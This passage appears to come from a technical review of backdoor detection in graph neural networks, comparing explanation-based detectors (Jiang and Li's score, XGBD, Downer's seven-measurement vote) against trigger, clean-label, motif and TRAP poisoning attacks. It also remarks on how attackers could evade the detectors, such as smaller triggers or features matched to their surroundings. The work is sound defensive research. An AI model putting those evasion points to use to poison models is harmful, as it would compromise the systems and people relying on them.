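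Jiang and Li also found that a small model may not have learned the trigger by the time its clean accuracy peaks. In a model with 4,611 parameters, the attack success rate was still low at that point, and stopping training after 50 rounds would have almost disabled the backdoor. With 27,973 parameters, attack success and clean accuracy rose together. The score relies on the model having learned the trigger well, so a half-learned trigger should be harder to detect, though also less dangerous.

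### Two later tests

Guan and colleagues tested the score again in 2023 as a baseline for their own detector, using three attacks on MUTAG, AIDS and ENZYMES (600 protein structures in six classes). Its accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Since 10% of the graphs carried a trigger, a detector that never flagged a graph would have reached 0.90. AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, not far above random guessing.

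Guan's group report an AUC of 0.61 for Zhang's attack on MUTAG. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain this low value, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. A detector that flags 72% of triggered graphs and 5% of clean ones, and ranks the rest at random, has an AUC of about 0.83. The score must therefore have separated the graphs much better in Jiang and Li's experiments than in Guan's.

Downer's group tested the score alone against six attacks. Average F1 ranged from 0.286, for triggers of three or four nodes that copy common patterns (motifs), to 0.617, for TRAP, which fits its edge changes to each graph. The other four attacks averaged between 0.506 and 0.569. In these tests 20% of the training graphs carried a trigger, so flagging every graph would give an F1 of 0.33. The score did better than that on all but the motif attack.

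F1 varied widely around the averages, depending on the dataset. Against TRAP, it was 0.031 on MUTAG and 0.875 on IMDB-MULTI, which contains very dense networks of film actors. This fits the weakness on sparse graphs, but density explains only part of the variation. Against Zhang's attack, F1 was only 0.435 on IMDB-BINARY, which is also dense, and 0.576 on the sparse AIDS molecules.

### What changed between the tests

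| | Jiang and Li | Guan and colleagues | Downer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer |
| GNN designs | GraphConv, GIN | GIN | GCN, GIN, GAT |
| Poisoning rate | 5% in the MUTAG example | 10% | 20% |
| Graphs to screen | New inputs | Training graphs | Training graphs |
| Result | Attack success 0.77 to 0.05 (MUTAG example) | AUC 0.54–0.66 | Average F1 0.286–0.617 |

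The explainer is a plausible cause of the gap. Guan's group describe GNNExplainer as the original setting, but Jiang and Li used integrated gradients. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* reports that restarting GNNExplainer from a new random mask on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings of the edges. Training for up to 1,600 rounds did not reliably fix this. If the ranking is partly random, so is the score, which pulls AUC towards 0.5. Neither re-evaluation reports results for the score alone with integrated gradients, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the explainer accounts for.

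The validation set may have mattered as much. Guan's group took theirs from the test data and used it to screen training graphs. The model had been trained on the graphs being screened but not on the validation graphs, so the two sets may score differently even when every graph is clean. The 1 in n + 1 argument then fails, because it requires the graphs being screened to be independent of the model's training data. The MUTAG results suggest that it did fail. An accuracy of 0.44 means 56 errors per 100 graphs. Only 10 of those 100 graphs contain triggers, so at least 46 of the 90 clean graphs must have been wrongly flagged.

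Downer's group also changed the formula. They measure how far the model's output is from the graph's label and take the absolute value of each change. Suppose the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.97 when only the explanation remains. Jiang and Li's retention effect is then −0.07, which raises the score. Taking the absolute value makes the change positive, which lowers the score, even though the detector is meant to find triggers that work better alone.

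The studies may not even have deleted edges in the same way. A program can remove an edge from the graph and recompute everything that depends on it, or it can keep the edge and block its message. Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours and two of those edges are deleted. The remaining message has weight 1 if the program recomputes the average, and 1/3 if it only blocks the other two. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* proves that the two operations always agree for GIN with sum aggregation, but they can differ for GCN and GATv2 (a version of GAT). The paper also scored fixed GNNExplainer rankings both ways, and the results differed in 7 of 11 combinations of dataset and model. This could have affected Downer's results for GCN and GAT, but it cannot explain Guan's, which all come from GIN.

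### When either of two parts is enough

All deletion tests handle redundant features poorly, whichever explainer they use. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a simple example, a small network whose output reaches its maximum when either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off either one doesn't change the output, so a deletion test rates both as unimportant. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a graph version from Faber and colleagues (2021). If either pattern A or pattern B is enough to put a graph in a class, and the graph contains both, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged.

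Suppose an attacker plants the same trigger twice, and the explainer returns only one copy. The model gives the full graph a 0.98 probability of the target label. Deleting the returned copy lowers this only to 0.97 because the other copy still works, and keeping the returned copy alone also gives 0.97. The score is therefore zero, well below the 0.87 of a graph with a single trigger, and may not raise an alarm. Even if it does, deleting the returned copy won't repair the graph, because the second copy still produces the target label.

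A single trigger can be redundant in the same way. Deleting ten of the roughly 62 edges in Zhang's Twitter trigger probably leaves enough edges to activate the backdoor.

The graph's own evidence for the target class can also keep the probability high after the trigger is deleted. In a clean-label attack, the attacker plants triggers only in graphs that already belong to the target class, so deleting the trigger might lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.85. In Downer's results, the score's average F1 was 0.506 against clean-label attacks and 0.537 against Zhang's, which suggests that this matters less than one might expect.

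Integrated gradients are better than simple deletion at finding important parts that are redundant. In Shrikumar's example, they give each input half the credit. In a graph with two triggers, they could highlight both, and the defender would delete both if the cut-off were generous enough. GNNExplainer's size penalty favors highlighting only one, since one copy is enough to preserve the prediction and the second only adds edges. Changing the explainer may therefore have made the score more vulnerable to redundancy as well as noisier.

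A defender could also repeat the test by deleting the first explanation, explaining what remains and scoring it again. In the example with two triggers, the second round would expose the remaining copy. But each round adds another chance of a false alarm on a clean graph, and a molecule with 16 bonds is too small for many rounds.

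## Testing whether the explanation alone reproduces the prediction

When a graph contains two copies of a trigger, deleting one barely changes the prediction, because the other is enough to produce the target label. Keeping only the explanation and discarding the rest of the graph can therefore catch triggers that a deletion test misses. Guan and colleagues' 2023 detector, XGBD (explanation-guided backdoor detection), uses only this half of Jiang and Li's test to search a training set for poisoned graphs.

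### Flagging the graphs a model learns first

A model's loss on a training graph is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the graph's label. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 1. In image classification, the loss often falls much faster early in training on triggered examples than on clean ones, because the model can easily learn to predict the label from the trigger. A defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore flags the images with the lowest early loss.

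Guan's group tried the same on graphs. They poisoned 10% of the training set and trained a GIN model for one pass through the data, when the gap between the average losses of clean and triggered graphs was widest. They then flagged the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. Of the flagged graphs, 28.57% on AIDS and 38.23% on ENZYMES carried a trigger. Random selection would have given about 10%, so a low early loss is some evidence of a trigger. But a defender who removed the flagged graphs would discard about two clean graphs for every triggered one and leave most of the triggered graphs in the training set. Guan's group suspect that a model needs longer to learn a subgraph than a patch of pixels.

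Lin, Li and Wang (*MADE*, 2024) got much less uniform results when they ran ABL's selection step against Xi's attack, also with 10% of graphs poisoned. Of the selected graphs, 34% carried a trigger on AIDS, 90% on PROTEINS and 93% on ENZYMES. On PROTEINS_full, a variant of the PROTEINS data, the figure was 10%, no better than chance.

The two groups' results on ENZYMES differ sharply. Guan's group also ran ABL there as a baseline against Xi's attack, and its accuracy of 0.88 implies a precision of only about 40%. ABL flagged 10 of every 100 graphs, and 10 carried a trigger, so the 12 errors must be six missed triggers and six false alarms. One possible reason for the difference is that Lin's group selected fewer graphs, which usually raises precision. A defender cannot know beforehand whether early loss will work on a given dataset.

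Lin and colleagues improved the selection without an explainer. They first selected graphs whose connected nodes had unusually dissimilar features, then added graphs with low loss until they had enough. On the AIDS dataset, the average similarity between neighbours was 0.98 in clean graphs and 0.85 in triggered ones. The share of selected graphs with a trigger rose from 34% to 82%. An attacker can counter this method by giving the trigger's nodes features that match their surroundings.

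### How XGBD works

1. The defender trains a helper model on the whole suspect training set. The helper should learn the backdoor, and nobody will deploy it.
2. For each training graph, an explainer extracts the subgraph that best accounts for the helper's prediction, up to a fixed size. By default the explainer is SubgraphX, with a limit of four nodes for MUTAG and AIDS and six for ENZYMES.
3. The defender widens the subgraph by one hop, adding every neighbouring node and the edges that connect it to the subgraph.
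4. The helper classifies the widened subgraph alone, and the defender computes the loss, using the label that the full graph has in the training set.
5. If the loss is at most 0.00001, the defender flags the graph. The helper must therefore give the label a probability of at least 0.99999.

The test can separate triggered graphs from clean ones because it limits the size of the explanation. Without a limit, the explainer could return the whole graph, which reproduces the prediction whether or not it contains a trigger. Four nodes can hold a small trigger, which is nearly enough on its own to make a backdoored model predict the target label. In a clean molecule, the evidence is usually spread over more than four atoms, so the model's confidence drops when it is given only part of the molecule. A clean molecule whose class depends on one small group of atoms would give the same result as a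 triggered one.

The limits in these experiments closely match the trigger sizes, which were 20% of the average graph size, or 3.6 nodes for MUTAG, 3.1 for AIDS and 6.5 for ENZYMES. A real defender would have to guess the trigger size. On MUTAG, however, Guan and colleagues also tried triggers of up to 40% of the graph, or about seven nodes, and detection became more stable as the triggers grew. If they kept the limit at four, part of a large trigger must have been enough to reproduce the prediction.

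Widening an explanation to include neighbouring nodes makes up for missing parts of the trigger. In the earlier invented graph, where the edge F–G joins a ring to the trigger triangle G–H–I, suppose the explainer returns only G and H. Their neighbours are F and I, so widening restores the whole triangle and adds one clean edge. In a dense graph, widening may add far too much. DBLP graphs average about ten nodes, and about 40% of node pairs have an edge. If the edges were placed at random, about 87% of the remaining nodes would be neighbours of a four-node explanation, so widening a clean graph's explanation would add nearly every other node.

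### The trap loss

XGBD trains its helper model with an unusual loss function. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on a graph, training minimises the average of

trap loss = (ℓ − γ)²

where γ is a constant, 0.5 by default. A graph with ℓ = 0.5 contributes nothing, so training has no reason to improve on it. Clean graphs should settle near this value, at which the model gives their label a probability of only 0.61. The aim is a model that fits triggered graphs well and clean graphs badly.

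The formula alone does not explain why triggered graphs escape the trap, because it penalises any loss below 0.5 too. Guan's group say that triggered graphs reach a low loss because they are easier to learn. The gradient suggests why they might then stay there. If z is the model's raw score for the correct label, before conversion to a probability, the slope of the trap loss is

−2(ℓ − γ)(1 − p)

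At p = 0.9 the slope is 0.079, which pulls the graph back towards the trap. At p = 0.99999 the slope is 0.00001, about 8,000 times smaller, so there is almost no pull on a triggered graph that passes the trap early in training.

Guan's group give ABL's loss as (ℓ − γ) × ℓ, also with γ = 0.5, which equals (ℓ − 0.25)² − 0.0625. Subtracting 0.0625 has no effect on training, so this is a trap loss with the trap at 0.25, within the range of γ (0.1 to 0.5) where XGBD worked well. If the program follows the printed formula, the ABL baseline is close to XGBD without an explainer, except that its model trained for 20 rounds instead of 100. Comparing the two thus gives a fair indication of what the explainer adds.

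### Results on three datasets

Guan and colleagues tested XGBD on MUTAG, AIDS and ENZYMES with 10% of graphs poisoned. They used Zhang's attack, Xi's attack and a third that plants the trigger on the nodes an explainer ranks as most important. The table shows XGBD's AUC, with ABL's in brackets.

| | Zhang's attack | Most-important placement | Xi's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.94 (0.84) | 0.90 (0.87) | 0.88 (0.76) |
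| AIDS | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.84 (0.84) | 0.74 (0.84) |
| ENZYMES | 0.96 (0.83) | 0.87 (0.84) | 0.88 (0.67) |

The explainer seems to help on MUTAG and ENZYMES but not on AIDS. The AIDS figures have standard deviations of up to 0.13, so ABL may not be better there, but they give no evidence that explanations improved the ranking. XGBD had the highest accuracy in all nine tests, between 0.92 and 0.98. An accuracy of 0.98 guarantees that the detector caught at least 80% of the triggered graphs, but an accuracy of 0.92 guarantees only 20%.

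Guan's group plot the losses on the explanations to show why the method works. All the triggered graphs have losses below 0.005, and more than 99% of the clean graphs have losses above it. This separation would give an AUC of at least 0.99, but none of the nine average AUCs is close to that, so the plot must show an unusually good case.

They also added the components one at a time, and the final result matches their figures for Zhang's attack on MUTAG. Training loss alone gave an AUC of 0.81. Adding explanations raised it to 0.92, then widening raised it to 0.93 and the trap loss to 0.94. The gain from explanations is convincing, but the other two are much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.08 for the full method. Accuracy rose more steadily, from 0.91 to 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98, so widening and the trap loss may still help at the chosen threshold.

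This makes it hard to accept Guan's claim that the trap loss explains XGBD's lead over Jiang and Li's score, which reached an AUC of only 0.61 in the same setting. XGBD scored 0.93 without the trap loss. It also scored 0.93 with GNNExplainer, which the Jiang and Li baseline used, so the explainer is not an obvious cause either. The remaining possible causes are the deletion half of the score and the size of the explanations. Neither would be surprising, because deleting a few bonds does so much damage to a small molecule.

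### Choosing an explainer, and what it costs

Guan's group ran XGBD with three explainers. Averaged over the nine tests, AUC was 0.87 with SubgraphX, 0.85 with PGExplainer and 0.82 with GNNExplainer. Four of the six ENZYMES values for PGExplainer and GNNExplainer are identical to the MUTAG values for the same attacks, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The explainers differ far more in speed than in AUC. The table gives the measured seconds per graph and the resulting time for a full dataset if graphs are explained one at a time.

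| | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, 188 graphs | 25.62 s, 80 min | 6.11 s, 19 min | 0.95 s, 3 min |
| AIDS, 2,000 graphs | 23.21 s, 12.9 h | 5.98 s, 3.3 h | 0.63 s, 21 min |
| ENZYMES, 600 graphs | 87.81 s, 14.6 h | 6.35 s, 64 min | 1.12 s, 11 min |

SubgraphX gets much slower as graphs grow. It takes longer on ENZYMES than on AIDS, even though ENZYMES has fewer than a third as many graphs, because those graphs are twice as large. GNNExplainer takes about the same time per graph on all three datasets.

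Thirteen hours is tolerable for a filter that runs once, and explaining graphs in parallel on 16 processors would cut the time for AIDS to under an hour. But a million molecules of the same size would need almost nine months of computing with SubgraphX, compared with about a week with PGExplainer. The small gain in AUC hardly justifies the extra time. Computation also matters to attackers. In *Stealthy Yet Effective*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose a way to place their triggers that needs less computation, because they consider the amount explainers need often prohibitive.

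### Later tests on whole graphs

Downer and colleagues ran XGBD on six datasets and six kinds of attack, with 20% of the training graphs poisoned. The table compares its average F1 with that of Jiang and Li's score. Flagging every graph as poisoned would give an F1 of 0.33.

| Attack | XGBD | Jiang and Li's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's random triggers | 0.608 | 0.537 |
| Random triggers, clean-label | 0.571 | 0.506 |
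| Random triggers on the least important nodes | 0.741 | 0.569 |
| Common motifs of three or four nodes | 0.193 | 0.286 |
| TRAP | 0.450 | 0.617 |
| Downer's adaptive attack | 0.392 | 0.569 |

XGBD did better against all three attacks that plant a random subgraph and worse against the three that design the trigger in some other way. For TRAP and the adaptive attack, this is probably because they choose individual edges to change. Those edges may be scattered across the graph, so that no small connected explanation can contain them all. That can't explain the result for motif triggers, which are compact. Downer's group note that such small triggers have limited influence on the model, and they left out the two film-actor datasets because the motif attack barely worked on them. A weak trigger is unlikely to push the loss on its explanation below a very strict threshold. The motif average also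 rests on only 26 attacks, compared with 544 for Zhang's.

Even against random triggers, an F1 of 0.608 is far below what the 2023 results would suggest. One reason is that the triggers were harder to detect. Guan's group used a density of 0.8 by default and found that detection improved with density. Downer's group included a density of 0.01, at which a random 12-node trigger has, on average, less than one edge. Such a trigger consists almost entirely of edges the attacker removed, which an explanatory subgraph cannot contain.

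The threshold may also have suited some datasets better than others. Against Zhang's attack, F1 was 0.789 on MUTAG, 0.708 on AIDS and 0.347 on DBLP, where flagging everything would have scored nearly as well. The DBLP result fits the worry about widening explanations in dense graphs. But XGBD scored 0.705 on IMDB-MULTI, which is much denser, so density cannot be the only cause. Guan and colleagues list setting the threshold automatically as future work.

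### Single nodes, and the return of early loss

The most extensive later test applied XGBD to node classification, a task it was not designed for. In *DShield*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed the nodes XGBD flagged, trained a new model on the rest and measured how often the attack still worked. Their main comparison covers seven of the ten label-changing attacks they tested, on four graphs, and runs XGBD once with PGExplainer and once with GNNExplainer. XGBD cut the attack success rate by more than half in only 3 of the 56 combinations of attack, graph and explainer. On the citation network Cora, Xi's attack succeeded 96% of the time with no defence, 97% after filtering with PGExplainer and 84% after filtering with GNNExplainer. ABL did no better, halving the success rate in 1 of 28 cases.

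These figures don't measure detection directly, because a filter could find many of the triggered nodes and still leave enough for the model to learn the backdoor. But XGBD clearly removed useful clean data on some graphs. With GNNExplainer, accuracy on clean nodes of the Flickr graph fell from about 51% to between 40% and 44%.

Yu and colleagues argue that GNNs also classify many normal nodes from small subgraphs, so a small explanation that reproduces the prediction does not indicate a trigger. This objection is much stronger for node classification than for graph classification, because a two-layer model uses only information within two steps of the node, and the node's own features may be nearly enough. Widening the explanation by one hop makes it even more likely that a clean node's explanation contains everything the model needs.

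XGBD looked better against GCBA and PerCBA, two clean-label attacks that alter only node features, where it more than halved the success rate in 9 of 16 combinations. In six of those nine, however, the attack succeeded less than 30% of the time even without the defence. The results also depended heavily on the explainer. On Cora, GCBA succeeded 82% of the time with no defence, 82% with PGExplainer and 5% with GNNExplainer, while PerCBA succeeded 85% of the time with no defence, 28% with PGExplainer and 81% with GNNExplainer. A defender who does not know the attack therefore has no basis for choosing between the explainers.

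Both later evaluations of XGBD come from groups promoting a rival detector, as did Guan's test of Jiang and Li's score. The later groups may have tuned XGBD less carefully than their own methods, but the weaknesses they report in its premise and its dependence on the explainer follow from how it works.

Other recent work has returned to using the loss early in training, without an explainer. In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the model does learn the target label for triggered nodes unusually early, but that the fall in loss soon spreads to clean nodes of the same class because message passing shares information between neighbouring nodes. A defender who measures the loss at a fixed point in training may therefore measure it too late.

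Jin and colleagues' detector looks for the training round in which the losses divide most clearly into two groups, and uses a different loss function to widen the early gap between them. It then gives the suspected nodes random labels and trains the model to forget the target label for them. Jin and colleagues report a false positive rate of nearly zero on graphs without triggers, and hardly any loss of accuracy.

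## Combining seven measurements of the explanation process

Jiang and Li's score and XGBD each use a single property of a graph's explanation, and each fails on some datasets and attacks. Downer and colleagues take seven measurements of every graph and flag it if enough of them look suspicious. They first posted the method in March 2024 under the title *Securing GNNs*. An earlier version covered five datasets and two kinds of attack. The version published in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* covers six datasets and six kinds of attack.

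Downer's group consider GNNExplainer's subgraphs too unreliable to use alone. However, each run also records the explainer's loss in every round, and the defender can run the model on the subgraph and on the rest of the graph. Some of these results may differ between triggered and clean graphs even when the subgraph is wrong.

### Five measurements of the graph and its explanation

**Prediction confidence** is the highest probability that the model gives to any class when it sees only the explanatory subgraph S:

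prediction confidence = max over classes c of P(c | S)

An attacker designs a trigger to be an easy shortcut to one class, so a subgraph that contains it should produce a very confident prediction. XGBD uses a similar test, but it uses the probability of the graph's own label and strictly limits the size of S. This measurement counts a confident prediction of any class, and GNNExplainer's size penalty is very light in these experiments, so S can be large. A large part of a clean graph may also produce a confident prediction.

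**Explainability score** is the removal effect minus the retention effect, with the absolute values described earlier, and should be higher for triggered graphs.

**Connectivity** measures how closely the nodes of the explanation are linked in the original graph. Many attacks plant a connected trigger, and even an incomplete explanation should contain some nodes that the attacker joined together. Downer's group describe connectivity as the proportion of node pairs that share an edge, but their formula divides by the number of nodes:

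connectivity = (number of linked pairs in S) / (number of nodes in S)

The two definitions give different results. If all the nodes in S are linked to one another, the proportion of linked pairs is always 1, but the printed formula gives 1.5 for four nodes and 5.5 for twelve. The formula therefore favours large explanations, and a clean graph with a large, dense explanation can score higher than a graph with a small trigger.

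**Node degree variance** concerns the whole graph. A node's degree, d(v), is the number of edges it has, and d̄ is the average degree of the n nodes:

degree variance = (1/n) × Σ (d(v) − d̄)²

Planting a trigger mixes two groups of nodes, and any difference between their average degrees adds to the variance in degree. Suppose 30 clean nodes have an average degree of 2 and 10 trigger nodes have an average degree of 5. The difference between the averages contributes 0.75 × 0.25 × 3², or about 1.7. If the averages are equal, this contribution is zero. The variance can even fall if the trigger nodes' degrees are more alike than those of the nodes they replaced.

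This is the only measurement that doesn't use the explainer. A defender could compute it without training a model at all.

**Subgraph node degree variance** applies the same formula to the nodes of S. The argument about mixed populations applies only if the explainer returns both trigger nodes and clean ones. If it returned only a fully connected trigger, every node would have the same degree and the variance would be zero. This measurement is therefore more useful when the explainer mistakenly includes clean nodes, an error that would weaken the other measurements.

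### Two measurements of the explainer's loss

GNNExplainer adjusts its mask round by round, and its loss usually falls as the mask improves. When a graph contains a strong trigger, the model predicts the target label once the mask favours a few trigger edges, which leaves little to improve. In a clean graph, the mask has to account for many parts that each matter a little, so the loss should fall more gradually.

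The **elbow** is the round in which the loss falls most steeply. **Curvature** is how sharply the loss curve bends. A simple way to measure the bend at round t is L(t − 1) − 2L(t) + L(t + 1), where L(t) is the loss in that round. Two invented curves show the expected difference:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered graph | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Clean graph | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

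The steepest fall ends in round 2 for the triggered graph, where the bend is 0.48, and in round 4 for the clean graph, where the bend is 0.08.

Downer's group found that small triggers could move the two measurements in the opposite direction from what the group expected. A small trigger has less influence on the model, so GNNExplainer may fit its mask mostly to the clean parts of the graph. The loss curve then looks much like a clean graph's, and its elbow may come later than average instead of earlier. A rule that flags only early elbows would miss such a graph.

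To deal with this, the detector measures how far each value lies from the clean validation graphs:

distance = (value − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

The formula is meant to flag unusual values in either direction, but it can't do this as printed. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the graphs, so a threshold at a given percentile would flag the same graphs as before. The formula needs an absolute value. If the elbow comes at round 40 on average in clean graphs, with a standard deviation of 10, then elbows at rounds 25 and 55 would both count as 1.5 standard deviations from the average.

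The group's program seems to do something of this kind, since the distance versions detected random triggers better than the raw versions did, especially when the triggers were small. The other five measurements did not show the reversal, and the detector uses their raw values.

### Which label the explainer explains

GNNExplainer can explain either the class that the model predicts or a class that the user specifies. Downer's group use the second setting and specify each graph's label in the dataset, which is the target label for a relabelled poisoned graph. The two settings give the same result if the model classifies every graph correctly, but Downer's group warn that the results can differ greatly if it doesn't.

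This choice ties the method to filtering training data. An input to a deployed model has no label yet, so the defender would have to explain the model's prediction instead, and the reported results might not hold.

### Thresholds and votes

The defender computes all seven measurements for a set of clean validation graphs, 50 by default. Each measurement's threshold is the 75th percentile of the clean values if triggered graphs should score high on it, or the 25th if they should score low. Each measurement beyond its threshold counts as one vote, and the defender flags any graph with at least k votes. Downer's group recommends a k between 2 and 4.

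The invented graph from earlier, a six-node ring joined by the edge F–G to a trigger triangle G–H–I, shows how the votes add up. Suppose the explainer returns the nodes F, G, H and I. These four nodes have four linked pairs, so connectivity is 4/4, or 1. Their degrees in this subgraph are 1, 3, 2 and 2, which gives a variance of 0.5. In the whole graph, seven nodes have degree 2 and two have degree 3, so the variance is only 0.17.

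Suppose also that the model gives the target label with probability 0.96 for the full graph, 0.95 for the explanation alone and 0.20 for the rest. Downer's group measure changes as distances between lists of class probabilities, which for two classes multiplies a change in probability by √2. The explainability score is therefore √2 × (0.76 − 0.01), or 1.06. The remaining values and all the thresholds are invented:

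| Measurement | This graph | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | 0.95 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Explainability score | 1.06 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Connectivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Degree variance, whole graph | 0.17 | 0.30 | No |
| Degree variance, subgraph | 0.50 | 0.60 | No |
| Elbow (absolute distance) | 1.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Curvature (absolute distance) | 0.6 | 1.1 | No |

The graph gets four votes, so the defender flags it whether k is 2, 3 or 4. The triangle hardly changes the spread of degrees, but the detector doesn't need every measurement to work on every trigger.

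The weakness of this rule is that clean graphs get votes too. Each threshold leaves about a quarter of clean graphs on the suspicious side, so a clean graph gets 7 × 0.25, or 1.75, votes on average. If the measurements were independent, 56% of clean graphs would get at least two votes, 24% at least three and 7% at least four. They are probably not independent, since several use the same explanatory subgraph. When one is high by chance, others are more likely to be high too, so the share of clean graphs with four or more votes would be higher than 7%.

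The best k also depends on the thresholds. In the earlier version of the paper, triggers that join each pair of nodes with a fixed probability were easiest to detect with five votes when the thresholds were at the median, three at the 75th percentile, and one at the 90th or above. With thresholds at the median, half of the clean graphs fail each test, so a single vote is weak evidence of a trigger.

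### The triggers in the experiments

Downer's group tested the detector on GCN, GIN and GAT models, using MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS, DBLP and two sets of film-actor networks, IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI. The tests covered 1,786 attack configurations, each a different combination of settings such as dataset, model and trigger. Four of the six kinds of attack are relevant here. The other two place triggers on unimportant nodes or train the triggers to evade the explainer.

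**Random triggers** follow Zhang's attack, which rewires randomly chosen nodes. Downer's group generated the wiring in three ways. Some triggers join pairs of nodes with a fixed probability. Small-world triggers have mostly local links and a few shortcuts, and preferential-attachment triggers have a few hubs with many links. Random triggers accounted for 544 configurations.

**Clean-label triggers** are random triggers planted only in graphs of the target class. Xu and Picek designed the attack partly to evade explanation tools (*Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, 2022). They imagined a defender who uses GNNExplainer to find the typical subgraphs of each class, then looks for graphs that lack the subgraphs of their labelled class. This filter would catch relabelled graphs but miss those that keep their original label. They left testing it to future work.

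With a poisoning rate of 10%, Xu and Picek's attack succeeded 85% to 88% of the time on MUTAG and about 98% of the time on NCI1, a larger set of molecules. This was somewhat surprising, because earlier work on images had found that planting triggers in correctly labelled examples was not enough by itself. The model could already classify those images from their ordinary content, so learning the trigger did little to reduce its training error. Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN learns several subgraphs that indicate a class, and that the trigger becomes another of them. If so, a poisoned graph has two good explanations, the trigger and a natural subgraph, and an explainer that returns only one may return the natural subgraph.

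**Motif triggers** are small patterns that recur in graphs. *Motif-Backdoor* (2022) chooses them based on their distribution in the data, without feedback from the victim's model. Downer's group describe these triggers as an attempt to look like clean structure, but *Motif-Backdoor* found that rarer patterns made more effective triggers. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a common motif that blends in and a rare one that works well. Only 26 configurations used motifs.

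**TRAP triggers** are sets of edge changes that the attacker computes separately for each graph, so there is no fixed pattern to search for. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) computes them on a substitute model, and the poisoned data also backdoor other GNN designs.

### Detection results

The highest F1 scores were 0.911 for random triggers, 0.884 for clean-label triggers, 0.872 for TRAP and 0.846 for motifs. Each appears to be an average for the dataset where the detector scored best. Averages over all datasets were lower, at 0.80 for random triggers and 0.74 for motifs.

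The combination appears to work much better than Jiang and Li's score or XGBD did on the same attacks, particularly on motifs. But Downer's averages use the value of k that worked best for each kind of attack, which a defender could not know beforehand. The scores also depend on the mix of graphs tested. The paper's plotted examples contain 30 triggered and 30 clean training graphs. Flagging every graph would score 0.67 on that mix, compared with 0.33 when 20% of the graphs carry a trigger.

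Choosing k after seeing the results changes the average F1 little, but it makes a large difference on some datasets. In the earlier version's tests on random triggers, F1 averaged 0.782 with two votes and 0.794 with three. Going from two votes to four raised F1 from 0.722 to 0.906 on MUTAG but lowered it from 0.704 to 0.557 on IMDB-BINARY.

Motif triggers were easier to detect with more lenient thresholds. Average F1 was 0.80 with thresholds at the median, 0.74 at the 75th percentile and 0.38 at the most extreme clean value. This fits the weak influence of triggers with only three or four nodes, which may push several measurements slightly above normal without making any extreme. The 26 configurations are too few to conclude much from small differences, but the drop to 0.38 is large.

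### Which measurements did the work

No measurement was reliable in every case. For random triggers, connectivity was the worst of the seven on PROTEINS and the best on IMDB-BINARY. In the main example, from MUTAG, the explainability score and connectivity separated triggered from clean graphs well. In further examples, the explainability score did less well on AIDS and PROTEINS, and connectivity did poorly on PROTEINS, where prediction confidence and whole-graph degree variance were the strongest.

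These differences support using several measurements, but the success of degree variance complicates the case for explanations, because a defender could get that number by counting edges. In the AIDS example, the attacker planted a ten-node preferential-attachment trigger in molecules that average about 16 atoms. This rewired well over half of an average molecule and gave some atoms an unusually large number of bonds. Degree variance unsurprisingly exposed the change, and a simple check of whether each atom has a chemically possible number of bonds might have done so too.

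Some of the other triggers were also very large. Random triggers had up to 12 nodes, more than the average DBLP graph, which has about ten. In the earlier version, triggers for IMDB-BINARY had 26 to 36 nodes, although the average graph in that dataset has 20. Such a trigger fits only into the larger graphs and can replace most of their structure, so detecting it is a different task from finding a small pattern in an otherwise normal graph.

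F1 generally rose with trigger size and attack success rate, so the detector works best against attackers who make little effort to hide. An attacker who used a smaller trigger and accepted a lower success rate would have a better chance of evading it.

### Changing the explainer, poisoning rate or validation set

Downer's group built the method around GNNExplainer because it provides all the necessary outputs. Captum's integrated gradients do not optimise a mask, so there is no loss curve from which to calculate the elbow and curvature. PGExplainer provides no node mask. It also trains one network for all graphs, so its training loss does not provide a separate curve for each graph.

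A defender who switches explainers therefore can't keep the same voting rule. With five independent measurements instead of seven, the share of clean graphs that get at least three votes by chance falls from 24% to 10%. Triggered graphs also have fewer chances to collect votes, so a different F1 score might reflect the stricter rule as well as the quality of the new explanations.

The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, twice the highest rate in Zhang's experiments, to make sure that the attacks were strong. At a lower rate, the model may learn the trigger less firmly, which weakens the signals that the measurements rely on. Precision also falls if the defender screens the whole training set, even when the measurements work equally well, because there are fewer triggered graphs to find among the same number of false alarms.

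The size of the validation set seems to matter less. The earlier version of the paper used 50 validation graphs and the published version used 20. The table shows the best F1 for random triggers in each, with the number of votes required in brackets.

| Dataset | 50 validation graphs | 20 validation graphs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 (3) | 0.76 (2) |
| MUTAG | 0.91 (4) | 0.94 (4) |
| AIDS | 0.82 (2) | 0.79 (2) |
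| PROTEINS | 0.91 (3) | 0.82 (2 or 3) |
| DBLP | 0.76 (2) | 0.72 (1) |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.70 (2) | 0.70 (2) |

The two columns come from different sets of attacks, so small differences mean little. The average for 20 graphs also includes IMDB-MULTI, where F1 was 0.84. Downer's group call the results comparable. That is fair for the average, but the drop on PROTEINS is considerable.

Percentile thresholds help explain why 20 graphs are nearly enough. The 75th percentile of 20 values depends on the middle of the upper half, so one unusual graph shifts it far less than it shifts Jiang and Li's threshold.

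The DBLP result is weaker than its F1 suggests. With 20 validation graphs, the best rule was to flag any graph that got at least one vote. If the measurements were independent, this rule would flag about 87% of clean graphs.

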